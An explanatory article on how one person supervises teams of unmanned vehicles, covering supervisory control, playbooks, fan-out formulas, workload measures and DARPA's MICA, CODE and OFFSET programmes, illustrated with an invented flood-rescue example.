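# Human supervision of teams of unmanned vehicles: from teleoperation to playbooks and policies

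## Why is control moving from driving vehicles to supervising teams?

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no one aboard. Armed forces use these vehicles for surveillance and strikes. Rescue services and power plant owners have begun to try them for search, inspection and security work. People still direct the vehicles from a distance, and for most of their history each one has needed at least one operator, often several. Since the early 2000s, engineers and psychologists have been trying to enable one person to direct a group of vehicles.

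To move people from driving vehicles to supervising teams, designers automate the steering of each vehicle and then the coordination among the vehicles. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that each sense and decide, and that coordinate with one another. The supervisor is the person responsible for one or more unmanned vehicles; many papers use "operator" for the same role.

### From hand control to a cooperating team

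An invented example shows what the supervisor does at each stage. A river has flooded a district of several hundred houses overnight, and a rescue coordinator has a few small camera drones to search for people on roofs and at upper windows.

The coordinator could fly one of the aircraft by hand. This is teleoperation, which here means continuous manual control of a vehicle from a distance. Sheridan (1989) defined the term more broadly, as the extension of human sensing and manipulation through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators. The coordinator holds the sticks, watches the video, corrects for gusts, steers round a power line, tries to remember which streets she has covered, and looks for people.

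Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe this work as a set of nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which covers routes, timing and forbidden areas, and the outermost is the mission, which involves reading the sensors and deciding how to respond. Periodic checks on the aircraft's health run alongside these loops. An outer loop fails if a loop inside it fails, so a person flying by hand has to attend to stable flight first and give the other tasks whatever attention is left. Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military aircraft, to people who got these priorities wrong. In the flooded district, a person flying by hand would neglect the search for survivors, which is the purpose of the flight.

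Under waypoint control, the coordinator marks points on a map and an autopilot flies the aircraft from one to the next. She no longer has to hold it level, so she can study the video properly and perhaps send up a second aircraft. But she still has to draw every route, make sure the two routes don't cross at the same height, and redraw both when a headwind drains one battery early.

Supervisory control means setting tasks for automation, watching it work and intervening when needed. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US National Research Council workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described its key feature as a computer that stands between the person and the process, much like a knowledgeable member of staff. The coordinator now outlines six streets and asks for a search at a certain height. The aircraft's computer works out the lanes, flies them and marks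 anything that may be a person.

Her own work follows a cycle of five roles described by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) summarises them as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. She plans by choosing the streets to search, teaches by instructing the computer, monitors progress, intervenes when the aircraft keeps circling a floating car, and learns from that to set up the next search differently.

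Waypoint control and supervisory control differ by degree. Cummings and colleagues classed every unmanned aircraft in the 2007 US military inventory as under some level of supervisory control. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation on which the computer offers no help at level 1 and disregards human input at level 10. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

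With a cooperating team, the coordinator no longer sets a task for each aircraft. She assigns the whole district to the group, puts the school and the care home first, and bars flights over the hospital's helicopter pad. The aircraft divide the streets among themselves and keep clear of one another. When one turns back with a low battery, nearby aircraft take over its streets. The coordinator judges whether a shape on a roof is a person, sends the boat if it is, and changes the priorities when the water rises.

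A supervisor also needs to be able to return to controlling a single aircraft. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, draw on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services. They write that the model of one operator for one vehicle "breaks down" as a fleet grows, and that people need to set intent and limits for the whole group while remaining able to inspect, redirect or take over one drone. They base this position paper on what practitioners told them and did with prototypes, and they did not measure and compare rescue outcomes.

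### Staff, radio links and tasks too large for one vehicle

The plainest reason for the change is the number of staff needed to control each vehicle. Miller, Funk and colleagues wrote in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002) that the unmanned aircraft then in use over Afghanistan were "said to require" four to five controllers each. Each controller was fully occupied with low-level control of the aircraft, its sensors or its other systems, often by joystick.

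The words "said to" mark that figure as hearsay, and other counts differ. Cummings and colleagues give a crew of two for both the Predator and the smaller Shadow. *Mixed-Initiative Control of Autonomous Unmanned Units Under Uncertainty* (Thrun, Gordon and colleagues, 2006), a contractor's report to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gives two to four people per vehicle in its abstract and five or more in its introduction. The counts probably differ because they include different staff. According to *CODE*, DARPA's description of a later programme, most systems needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. By any of these counts, each added vehicle needs at least one more person.

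Miller and colleagues thought that continuously controlling several vehicles by hand would demand more attention than one person has. They thought that assigning several people to each vehicle might work for a cooperating team, but would remove much of the reason for having the team.

Radio links are another weak point of teleoperation. A person steering by video sees where the vehicle was a moment ago, and their correction takes time to arrive, so delay alone can make manual control clumsy or unsafe. Some early work on supervisory control dealt with vehicles under water, where radio signals don't travel far. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of such vehicles and their manipulators, with particular attention to human supervision of semi-autonomous systems.

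On land, towns and mountains interrupt the signal, and an enemy may jam it. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, concluded that squads of three to ten ground robots in combat need short messages and the ability to carry on alone if no further message arrives. A robot may also have to move to regain contact, and each transmission may reveal its position to the enemy. These constraints favour sending a vehicle a task in one brief message over steering it through an unbroken stream of video and commands.

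Some jobs also need several vehicles at once. One aircraft cannot watch a weakening dyke and search the streets behind it at the same time. Miller and colleagues listed more ambitious uses, including constant observation of the whole Amazon or Indian Ocean, quick reconnaissance of a building by many small robots, and unmanned "wingmen" for a human pilot. DARPA added that when a commander has a mixed group of specialised aircraft, the mission does not depend on one aircraft that carries everything. In 2002 these uses were mostly hopes. Unmanned aircraft generally flew alone, and operations inside the United States required the authorities to clear the airspace of piloted aircraft, an early case of rules limiting what the technology might allow.

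### MICA and CODE

DARPA ran two programmes on this problem, both long finished. The earlier one was Mixed-Initiative Control of Automata-teams (MICA), where "mixed initiative" means that the person and the software can each propose the next step. According to Miller and colleagues, its goal was for one person to control five or more unmanned combat aircraft in a realistic military simulation. Thrun and colleagues give the same figure in their abstract but refer to tens of vehicles in their introduction.

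Thrun and colleagues worked on MICA from late 2001 to the end of 2003. They built a layered planner that covered paths for single aircraft, coordination between aircraft, team make-up and the supervisor's commands. The planner used a partially observable Markov decision process. It kept a probability for each possible state of the world, such as each place where a missile battery might stand, chose the best actions given those probabilities, and recalculated as reports came in. The supervisor could add constraints at several layers, by voice if necessary. Thrun and colleagues reported that the method could run within a planning cycle for ten or more aircraft, and they demonstrated it in the laboratory and on the programme's simulation platform. They regarded a thinking enemy as the hardest source of uncertainty and left it out for the first two years.

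Their difficulty in displaying the plan is more directly relevant to supervision. They could compute a plan for ten aircraft more easily than they could show one to the person responsible for it. Such a plan prescribes an action for every situation that might come up, and they found it "extremely difficult to convey in a single picture". They tried drawing it as a landscape in which the aircraft climbs towards its goal and away from threats, but newcomers did not easily understand the picture, and it became useless once the problem involved time.

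The later programme was Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. A "denied" environment is one where an enemy blocks radio or satellite navigation. DARPA aimed to cut the radio bandwidth the aircraft needed and the mental burden on their supervisors (*CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air Systems*, 2016). The aircraft would keep assessing their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions to one mission commander, who would approve or reject them and could change the mission at any time.

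Flight tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series in which a human commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. The aircraft then searched for, located and engaged targets behind a simulated air defence, operating for long periods without radio links or satellite navigation. The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. The programme manager said that existing practice was to have at least one operator per aircraft, but that with CODE one operator could command several (DARPA, 2019). Older aircraft that lost contact reverted to their last programmed mission, whereas the CODE aircraft kept sharing information and adapting to new threats. DARPA then passed the software to the US Navy.

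The tests are good evidence that aircraft can keep cooperating when the link fails, but weaker evidence about how well a person can supervise them. The stand-in aircraft had roughly a tenth of the speed and performance of those for which DARPA intended the software, and many of the aircraft and all of the threats were simulated. DARPA's announcements of the tests include no measurements of the commander's workload or mistakes. The approval scheme also depends on the link that an enemy would attack. Once contact was lost, the aircraft acted on the intent that the commander had given them beforehand, so it matters a great deal how well a person can state intent in advance.

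### Giving orders to a team

The obvious way to direct several robots is what Young and Kott call sequencing. The person gives each robot its own task, one after another, then adjusts the timing until the tasks fit together. The person has to do this coordination mentally. Six aircraft over the flooded district form 15 pairs that might get in each other's way or search the same street twice, and ten aircraft form 45. In a multi-agent system, the vehicles check for these conflicts themselves, and the supervisor can give instructions to the team as a whole.

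Miller and colleagues compare this with the captain of a sports team, who can direct teammates while playing because everyone knows what each named play means. It is a form of delegation, which means giving a subordinate a task and some authority over how to do it while keeping responsibility for the result. A supervisor needs a language for delegating, and researchers have developed two main ones. A playbook is a library of named team plans, together with the planner and interface that turn the supervisor's call into a plan the vehicles can carry out. A policy is an advance statement of either how much each kind of outcome or request is worth or what the vehicles may, must or must not do. One system can use both, and the technical adviser for autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory described the concept for CODE as "play-based tactics".

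Delegation also creates work for the supervisor. Draper and van Breda, writing for a NATO research group on the supervision of several vehicles, point out that when a vehicle can depart from the plan, the supervisor must judge its decisions quickly and work out how each one affects the rest of the mission. Merritt and colleagues add that small uncertainties can spread through a group, for instance when priorities conflict or nobody is sure who approved what.

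How the vehicles coordinate affects what the supervisor can ask of them. In the centrally planned team that Young and Kott describe, a chief robot receives the mission, splits it into tasks such as patrolling the second floor or watching the front yard, assigns them, collects reports and revises the plan. The supervisor can ask to see the plan and change part of it, but the team depends on the chief robot and the communication links to it.

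A decentralised swarm has no leader. Each member reacts to what it senses by following simple rules, often modelled on animal behaviour, and may learn what the others are doing only from the traces they leave. Over the flooded district, the rules might be "keep your distance from your neighbours" and "move towards streets nobody has searched". The swarm could keep searching after losing several aircraft. The coordinator could change the rules or the search boundary, but she would have no plan showing which aircraft will reach the school, or when. Most real designs mix the two approaches, and people use the word "swarm" loosely. DARPA, for example, called the CODE aircraft a swarm, although they planned and allotted tasks jointly.

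*PA-SaR* (2026) uses simulation to test what central task assignment adds to a robot team. It compares three kinds of four-robot rescue team on 216 matched maps, each with 20 motionless victims and a fire. Robots that shared no information took an average of 137 steps to observe 70 per cent of the accessible ground. Robots that shared their observations took 108, whether or not a central allocator also assigned them tasks, so sharing alone was enough to spread them out. The allocator did reduce duplicated search, and it raised the proportion of runs in which the team found every surviving victim. It was software, however, so the results don't show what a human supervisor would contribute.

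Coordination software can handle much larger teams. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that makes the system, reports coordinating simulated teams of 200 aircraft. That result doesn't show how many aircraft one person can understand.

### Workload and situation awareness

Two ideas from psychology, workload and situation awareness, describe the human side. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the person's capacity. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes it as the cost to the person of meeting the mission's requirements. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next, three levels that Chen and colleagues take from the psychologist Mica Endsley. The flood coordinator perceives that one battery is low, comprehends that this aircraft is covering the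 school, and projects that in ten minutes nobody will be watching the school. She could notice the low battery without working out the other two.

For workload, many studies use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate a task they are doing or have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. They also go through the 15 possible pairs of scales and choose from each pair the one closer to their own idea of workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is a weighted average:

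overall workload = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose the coordinator rates mental demand 80, temporal demand 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order. Her score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. On the performance scale, a high rating means she thinks she did badly. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two methods, with mixed results on which was more sensitive.

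The workload score is a person's own report, and it may not match their performance. Hart notes that someone may perform well but under unacceptable strain, and that quiet monitoring can produce very high workload even though it looks easy. This matters for supervisors, who spend much of their time watching automation that is working properly. Workload is also not a reliable measure of situation awareness. In the studies Hart reviewed, the two sometimes rose together, sometimes moved in opposite directions and sometimes showed no relation.

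Hart also thought the field was a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is too high whatever the task. With the same people and the same display, NASA-TLX can show that six aircraft give the coordinator a higher workload than three, but it cannot determine her fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively.

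## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Engineers usually estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise, from two times rather than from workload scores. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor must attend to a vehicle to restore good performance. One person can supervise more vehicles when neglect time is longer and interaction time is shorter.

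### Fan-out from neglect time and interaction time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derived fan-out by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. Suppose each drone over the flooded district can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the coordinator's attention. Once she has dealt with the first drone, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again, which is long enough to deal with four others. Counting the first one, she can supervise five:

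FO = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

If she took on a sixth, every drone would have to wait 30 seconds for her in each round.

The same reasoning applies to a team with different kinds of vehicles. Each vehicle's neglect time has to be long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. Suppose the coordinator also has a robot boat that needs 60 seconds of attention and then runs alone for 90. She could add it to a team of three drones, but not to a team of four, because attending to four drones would take 120 seconds.

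Fan-out can also be calculated from the share of a person's time that one vehicle takes. Each drone takes 30 seconds out of every 150, or a fifth of the coordinator's time, so five drones take all of it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this share "robot attention demand" and define fan-out as one divided by it. Researchers can then estimate fan-out from an experiment with a single robot. *Plan or not* (2014) did this for a search-and-rescue task in which people also solved puzzles whenever the robot did not need their attention. Fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, which means the robots took about 43 and 60 per cent of a person's time, respectively.

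Fan-out depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's performance as a curve that falls with the time since it last had attention. Neglect time ends when the curve crosses a threshold chosen by the designer. If the coordinator decides that a drone may drift some way off its search lanes before she corrects it, its neglect time might rise from 120 to 240 seconds. Fan-out would then rise from five to nine, although neither she nor the drone had become any more capable. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot left for longer may also take longer to correct, which would cancel some of the gain.

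### How researchers measure the times

Most of an interaction takes place in the supervisor's head, so it cannot be measured with a stopwatch. Olsen and Wood's 2004 conference paper *Fan-out* divides an interaction into four parts. The supervisor looks over all the robots and picks one, recalls what it was doing and what its problem was, works out a solution, and gives the command. The second part is a switch cost, the extra time needed to change from one task to another. Olsen and Wood found that giving the command took up only a minor part of the total. They also expected the first two parts to take longer with more robots, so a designer who measures interaction time with one vehicle will probably underestimate it for ten.

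Neglect time was also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot at a random place with a random goal and timed it until it stopped making progress. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that people saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early. They also gave it short, safe goals because they did not trust it to find its own way around obstacles. The researchers also had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the attention a person gave it.

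They therefore replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is:

FO = AT ÷ IT

Activity time equals neglect time plus the part of the interaction the robot spends working. If the robot works throughout the interaction, AT = NT + IT and the formula gives the same answer as before. If it stands still until the person has finished, AT = NT and the answer is lower by one. A drone that hovers while the coordinator plans its next search therefore has a fan-out of four instead of five.

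Researchers can measure fan-out by adding robots until the team stops doing any better, but this takes many trials. As a quicker estimate, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could handle, and took the average number moving. From that figure and the activity time, they calculated the interaction time, which they called "interaction effort" because they did not claim it was an exact time.

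Olsen and Wood had eight people use robots to search simulated mazes for ten targets in a series of races. They offered cash prizes because some earlier participants had taken their payment and made little effort. The robots all had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

| Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
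| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and carries on | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route round what it senses | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 | 9.09 |

If the formula holds, robots with the same controls should need the same interaction effort, and the three values did not differ significantly. A smaller display that made people scroll around the maze raised the effort by 25 to 46 per cent. These results support the formula fairly well, but they only show that it is consistent with the data, since nobody measured interaction time separately. The pattern also did not hold when fan-out fell close to one. People then spent nearly all their time commanding a single robot and hardly planned.

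The maze results also show that a high fan-out may be of little use. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robot to a fifth of its top speed, its fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, because a slow robot takes longer to run into something. Olsen and Goodrich had already warned that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but does not get it to the target any sooner. A task may also have too little work for all the robots a person could supervise, since two targets never need more than two robots. However, *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which studied large swarms of simple robots, found some tasks on which performance never levelled off as the number of robots grew.

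Crandall and colleagues measured the times differently, by forcing people to neglect their robots. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. After each interaction, the software locked them out for a set period, during which they did arithmetic or drove a second robot. The researchers recorded how far each robot's progress fell during the lockout and how long the student then took to restore it. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a series of waypoints still worked at about 40 per cent of capacity. Robots that took one instruction at a time, or that students steered by joystick, had nearly or completely stopped making progress.

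When eight people repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, the waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better. But its estimate of its own position was often wrong, and its best performance was worse than that of the robot that took single instructions. Neglect times measured in a simulator may therefore be longer than those in the field.

### Time that vehicles spend waiting

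The basic formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each vehicle the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that vehicles often have to wait, for any of three reasons:

- *Interaction wait:* the supervisor is attending to the vehicle but has not yet solved its problem and sent a command.
- *Queue wait:* she is busy with another vehicle.
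- *Wait from lost situation awareness:* she has not noticed that the vehicle needs her.

The interaction wait is already part of IT. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two together as wait time (WT) and put the sum in the denominator:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

In the flooded district, suppose a drone waits on average ten seconds while the coordinator finishes with another one, and 30 seconds because she has not noticed that it has stopped. Those 40 seconds turn the 30 seconds of interaction into 70:

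FO = 120 ÷ (30 + 40) + 1 ≈ 2.7

Her estimated capacity has fallen from five drones to fewer than three, even though the drones are just as capable and she works just as fast once she turns to one.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people each supervised four aircraft, which flew their own routes between targets. The participants were students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had worked with unmanned aircraft in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

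The software gave four levels of help, and three people worked at each level. At the lowest level, people read the schedule from a table, and at the second they saw the same information as a coloured timeline. The third level also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested ways to spread the work. At the fourth level, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell call this management by exception, although the person still had to change routes and plans.

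Lost awareness caused by far the longest waits, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds in the queue. It accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of help. The 36 per cent fall came under management by exception, which cut the work by automating the final actions, but people still failed to notice when a plan needed changing.

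With the third level of help, people unexpectedly became absorbed in improving the schedule that the software kept flagging and lost track of the aircraft. Following a suggestion sometimes removed one conflict but created another. In the harder session, aircraft spent significantly more time in the queue with this level of help than under management by exception.

This experiment is better evidence that waits matter than of exactly how long they are. Three people at each level are too few to rank the levels, and the waits from lost awareness did not differ significantly between levels overall. The software recorded lost awareness whenever an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing, so it may have counted some people who had seen the problem and were still thinking about it. Cummings and Mitchell calculated how capacity would change, but they tested people only with four aircraft,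 not with two or six. A person with two aircraft would probably have shorter queues than the formula assumes.

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme call average neglect time and interaction time "not rich enough" to predict much of what vehicles do. They replaced these averages with four sets of recorded samples: how a vehicle's condition changes while it has attention, how it changes without attention, how long the supervisor takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one she tends to choose. A computer simulation uses these samples to run a whole mission, so a designer can test a new interface or a more capable vehicle before building it. But the supervisor still deals with one vehicle at a time, and the vehicles still work independently.

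### When the vehicles cooperate

Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent if none can do another's job and none affects how well another performs. The cooperating drones over the flooded district meet neither condition. A drone that takes over another's streets may need new instructions. The basic formula assumes that attending to one vehicle doesn't affect the others, so it leaves out this extra work. It also leaves out any work the team saves the supervisor by solving a problem on its own.

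Crandall and colleagues found such a saving when they tested their predictions. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, used these times to predict how quickly a person with three robots would collect nine goals, and then gave the task to 24 others. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but people finished much sooner than predicted in complex mazes with the less capable robots. Any robot could collect any goal, so people stationed the robots in different areas, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest.

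In other tasks, dependence between robots makes the supervisor's job harder. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* separates tasks by how fast the supervisor's work grows. If the robots are independent, the work grows in proportion to their number, and fan-out suits this case. If the robots have to coordinate closely and the supervisor manages the coordination, the work grows faster, as the number of pairs of robots does.

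To measure this extra work, researchers extended Crandall and colleagues' model by dividing a vehicle's neglect time into two parts. Free time is what the supervisor can spend as she likes. Occupied time (OT) is what she has to spend on other vehicles to keep them in step with the first. Coordination demand (CD) is the occupied share:

CD = OT ÷ NT

Suppose the coordinator leaves a drone alone for 120 seconds but spends 48 of them redirecting nearby vehicles to coordinate with it. The coordination demand is 48 ÷ 120, or 0.4. She has 72 seconds left for anything else, whereas under the fan-out formula all 120 would count as free. A coordination demand of 1 would mean she had no free time.

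The researchers first tested the measure on a task that needs very close coordination. Fourteen people used two simulated robots to push a box along a corridor. When they drove the robots by hand, they had to switch constantly between the two, nobody did any of the secondary task, and coordination demand was 1. When they could also set waypoints for both robots, they gained some free time and coordination demand fell. With waypoints, a robot required more coordination when its partner was a different, less capable model than when the two were identical.

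In a second experiment, 19 people searched damaged buildings with six simulated robots. Three had laser scanners and could draw the map, and the other three had cameras and could find victims. A person could mark a victim only in areas a scanner robot had already mapped. When each scanner robot followed a camera robot automatically, the coordination demand of the camera robots dropped sharply. People also found slightly more victims, but the difference was not statistically significant.

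However, coordination demand did not predict how many victims a person found. It measures how people divide their time, but not whether they search in sensible places. Giving the scanner robots a longer range raised both their coordination demand and the number of victims found, because one large map gave the camera robots plenty to do. The measure helps show where a supervisor's time goes, and automatic following shows how a designer might save some of it, but the measure doesn't establish how many vehicles one person can supervise.

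### When the supervisor misjudges the vehicle

Olsen and Wood's participants had stepped in early because they did not trust their robots. Two decades later, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, built a model around that behaviour. They argue that neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with what the person does, and they replace it with separate measures of how long the robot can work by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, which they call potential fan-out. The further the person's estimate is from the truth, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit.

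The original formula shows how an error in either direction reduces the number of drones the coordinator can keep working. Each drone can still search alone for 120 seconds. If she thinks it can manage only 60 and returns to it that often, she has time for 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or three drones. If she thinks it can manage 180, each drone searches for 150 seconds, including the 30 in which she attends to it, and then sits idle for 60. With five drones, an average of about 3.6 would be working at any moment.

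In the study by Perkins and colleagues, the two most widely used earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) repeated the comparison in a new simulated setting with more uncertainty and again found the new model more accurate. The new model also has a ceiling once the researchers correct for measurement error, whereas the older ones have none. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same advantage across three experiments. Perkins concludes that fan-out depends on how well the person's attention matches the robot's ability, not on autonomy alone. On this view, a drone that can search alone for ten minutes won't raise the coordinator's fan-out if she still checks it every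 minute.

These experiments work only if researchers know what the person believes about each robot. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes simulated escape rooms built for such research. The player sends robots to fetch keys and open locks within a time limit, and no player can finish in time with only one robot. In the first version, the player estimates how long each robot will work alone, and a timer counts down from that estimate. The software compares the estimate with the time the robot actually needs, calculated from distance and speed, and records how many robots are active each second.

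The arrangement gives clean measurements, but the timers also remind the player which robot needs attention next. A rescue coordinator without them would probably forget more. The more accurate model also requires knowing how people judge a system's vehicles, which a designer learns by watching them use it. That information may not exist when the first design decisions are due.

Perkins also extended the model to group commands, where a person gives one instruction to several robots. The older formulas do not cover this case, because they apply only when the person interacts with each robot separately. Group commands let one person supervise a much larger team, but they make it harder to see what any one robot is doing and to redirect it.

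### Design estimate or staffing limit?

Fan-out is most useful for comparing designs. The coordinator's fan-out is 2.7 drones, with 120 seconds of neglect time, 30 of interaction and 40 of waiting. Cutting interaction time by ten seconds would raise it to 3.0. Letting the drones search alone for 30 seconds longer would raise it to about 3.1, and halving the waits, perhaps with a better alarm, would raise it to 3.4. If the formula left out waiting time, faster interaction would look like the best improvement and the benefit of a better alarm would be missed.

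A safe limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise would be lower than the fan-out. At a fan-out of five, five drones fill all of the coordinator's time and leave none for a phone call from the hospital. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the original example, 70 per cent of the coordinator's time is enough for 3.5 drones. They write that even the version with waits does not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control, and they intend it only as an upper limit.

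The averages also hide the worst moments. If three drones stop at once, the third waits a minute for the coordinator however good the averages are, which may be too long if the drone is drifting towards a power line. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* shows by mathematics and simulation that the largest manageable team depends on how much the times vary and on the order in which the person serves the robots. It also finds that this team is never smaller than the fan-out estimate. This is compatible with the overestimates that Perkins and colleagues found, because the result concerns how requests for attention fit together in time, while the overestimates come from experiments with people, who misjudge what a robot can do.

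One way around the problem is to predict overload as it develops. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted the work on fan-out into a model that tracks time pressure from moment to moment and, using eye movements, where the supervisor is looking. In their simulation, unmanned aircraft were damaged if they crossed hazard areas. The model triggered a warning when it predicted that the supervisor would fail to prevent damage, and these warnings halved the damage rate.

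## What overloads the supervisor?

Fan-out formulas treat the supervisor's attention as blocks of time, such as 30 seconds for one drone and 30 for the next. To find out what supervisors do in that time and when it overloads them, researchers have put sensors on people supervising dozens of vehicles and estimated their workload every few seconds. The number of vehicles was a poor predictor of overload, which depended more on what the supervisor had to work out or do by hand.

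### One alert, then three

The coordinator is studying a dark shape on a roof when a drone on the far side of the flooded district stops in front of a power line. She first has to notice that it has stopped. Failures to notice caused by far the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. She then goes through the four parts of an interaction that Olsen and Wood described: she picks this drone over another that has a low battery, works out again where it is and what lies beyond the power line, decides to send it round by the canal, and gives the order. Finally, she has to find the shape on the roof again and remember what she had made of it.

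Several alerts at once slow this work down. Suppose she needs 5 seconds to choose the stopped drone, 10 to rebuild the picture, 10 to decide and 5 to give the order. After 15 seconds, a second drone stops. If she finishes with the first before turning to the second, both are working again after 60 seconds. If she switches immediately, she later has to choose the first drone again and rebuild the picture, so the two take 75 seconds. If a third drone stops 15 seconds into her work on the second, and she switches again, the three take 120 seconds instead of 90. The other drones can search alone for only 120 seconds, so more of them will be stopping by the time she finishes. She may still be right to switch, for instance if the second drone is drifting towards the wire.

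### A hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme tested large mixed groups of small aircraft and ground vehicles in mock towns that the US military uses for training. For *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's supervisors during the last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

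The supervisor wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles in a model of the town. A mission plan the team had written beforehand sent out the first wave. After that, the supervisor issued "tactics", such as surveying a building, and central software chose suitable vehicles unless the supervisor named them. The vehicles looked for printed markers that represented bombs, hostile people and intelligence. Some markers could disable a vehicle that came too close.

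Two people took turns as supervisor. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years, and normally used the interface for three to eight hours a week. They were probably about as skilled as anyone could be, so their results show what was possible with this system, not what a newly trained soldier would manage.

Adams and colleagues divided workload into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software calculated the average of each signal over 30 seconds, its variability and whether it was rising or falling. Neural networks turned these features into a score for each component, and every five seconds the software combined the scores, with equal weight, into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload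 and 25 or less as underload.

Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 per cent) reached the overload threshold, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The estimates averaged 46.6, with a high of 70.2, and none fell into underload.

The overload did not rise and fall with the number of vehicles. The table shows how many vehicles were available in some of the shifts, but fewer were active at any one time.

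| Shift | Vehicles available | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 5 of 574 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Varied, up to 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 25 of 1,094 | 2.3% |
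| 18 November, 13:30 (two supervisors, one measured) | 140 real, later 50 simulated as well | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

The same person supervised both of the 11 November shifts in the table and was overloaded about ten times as often with 26 vehicles as with 80.

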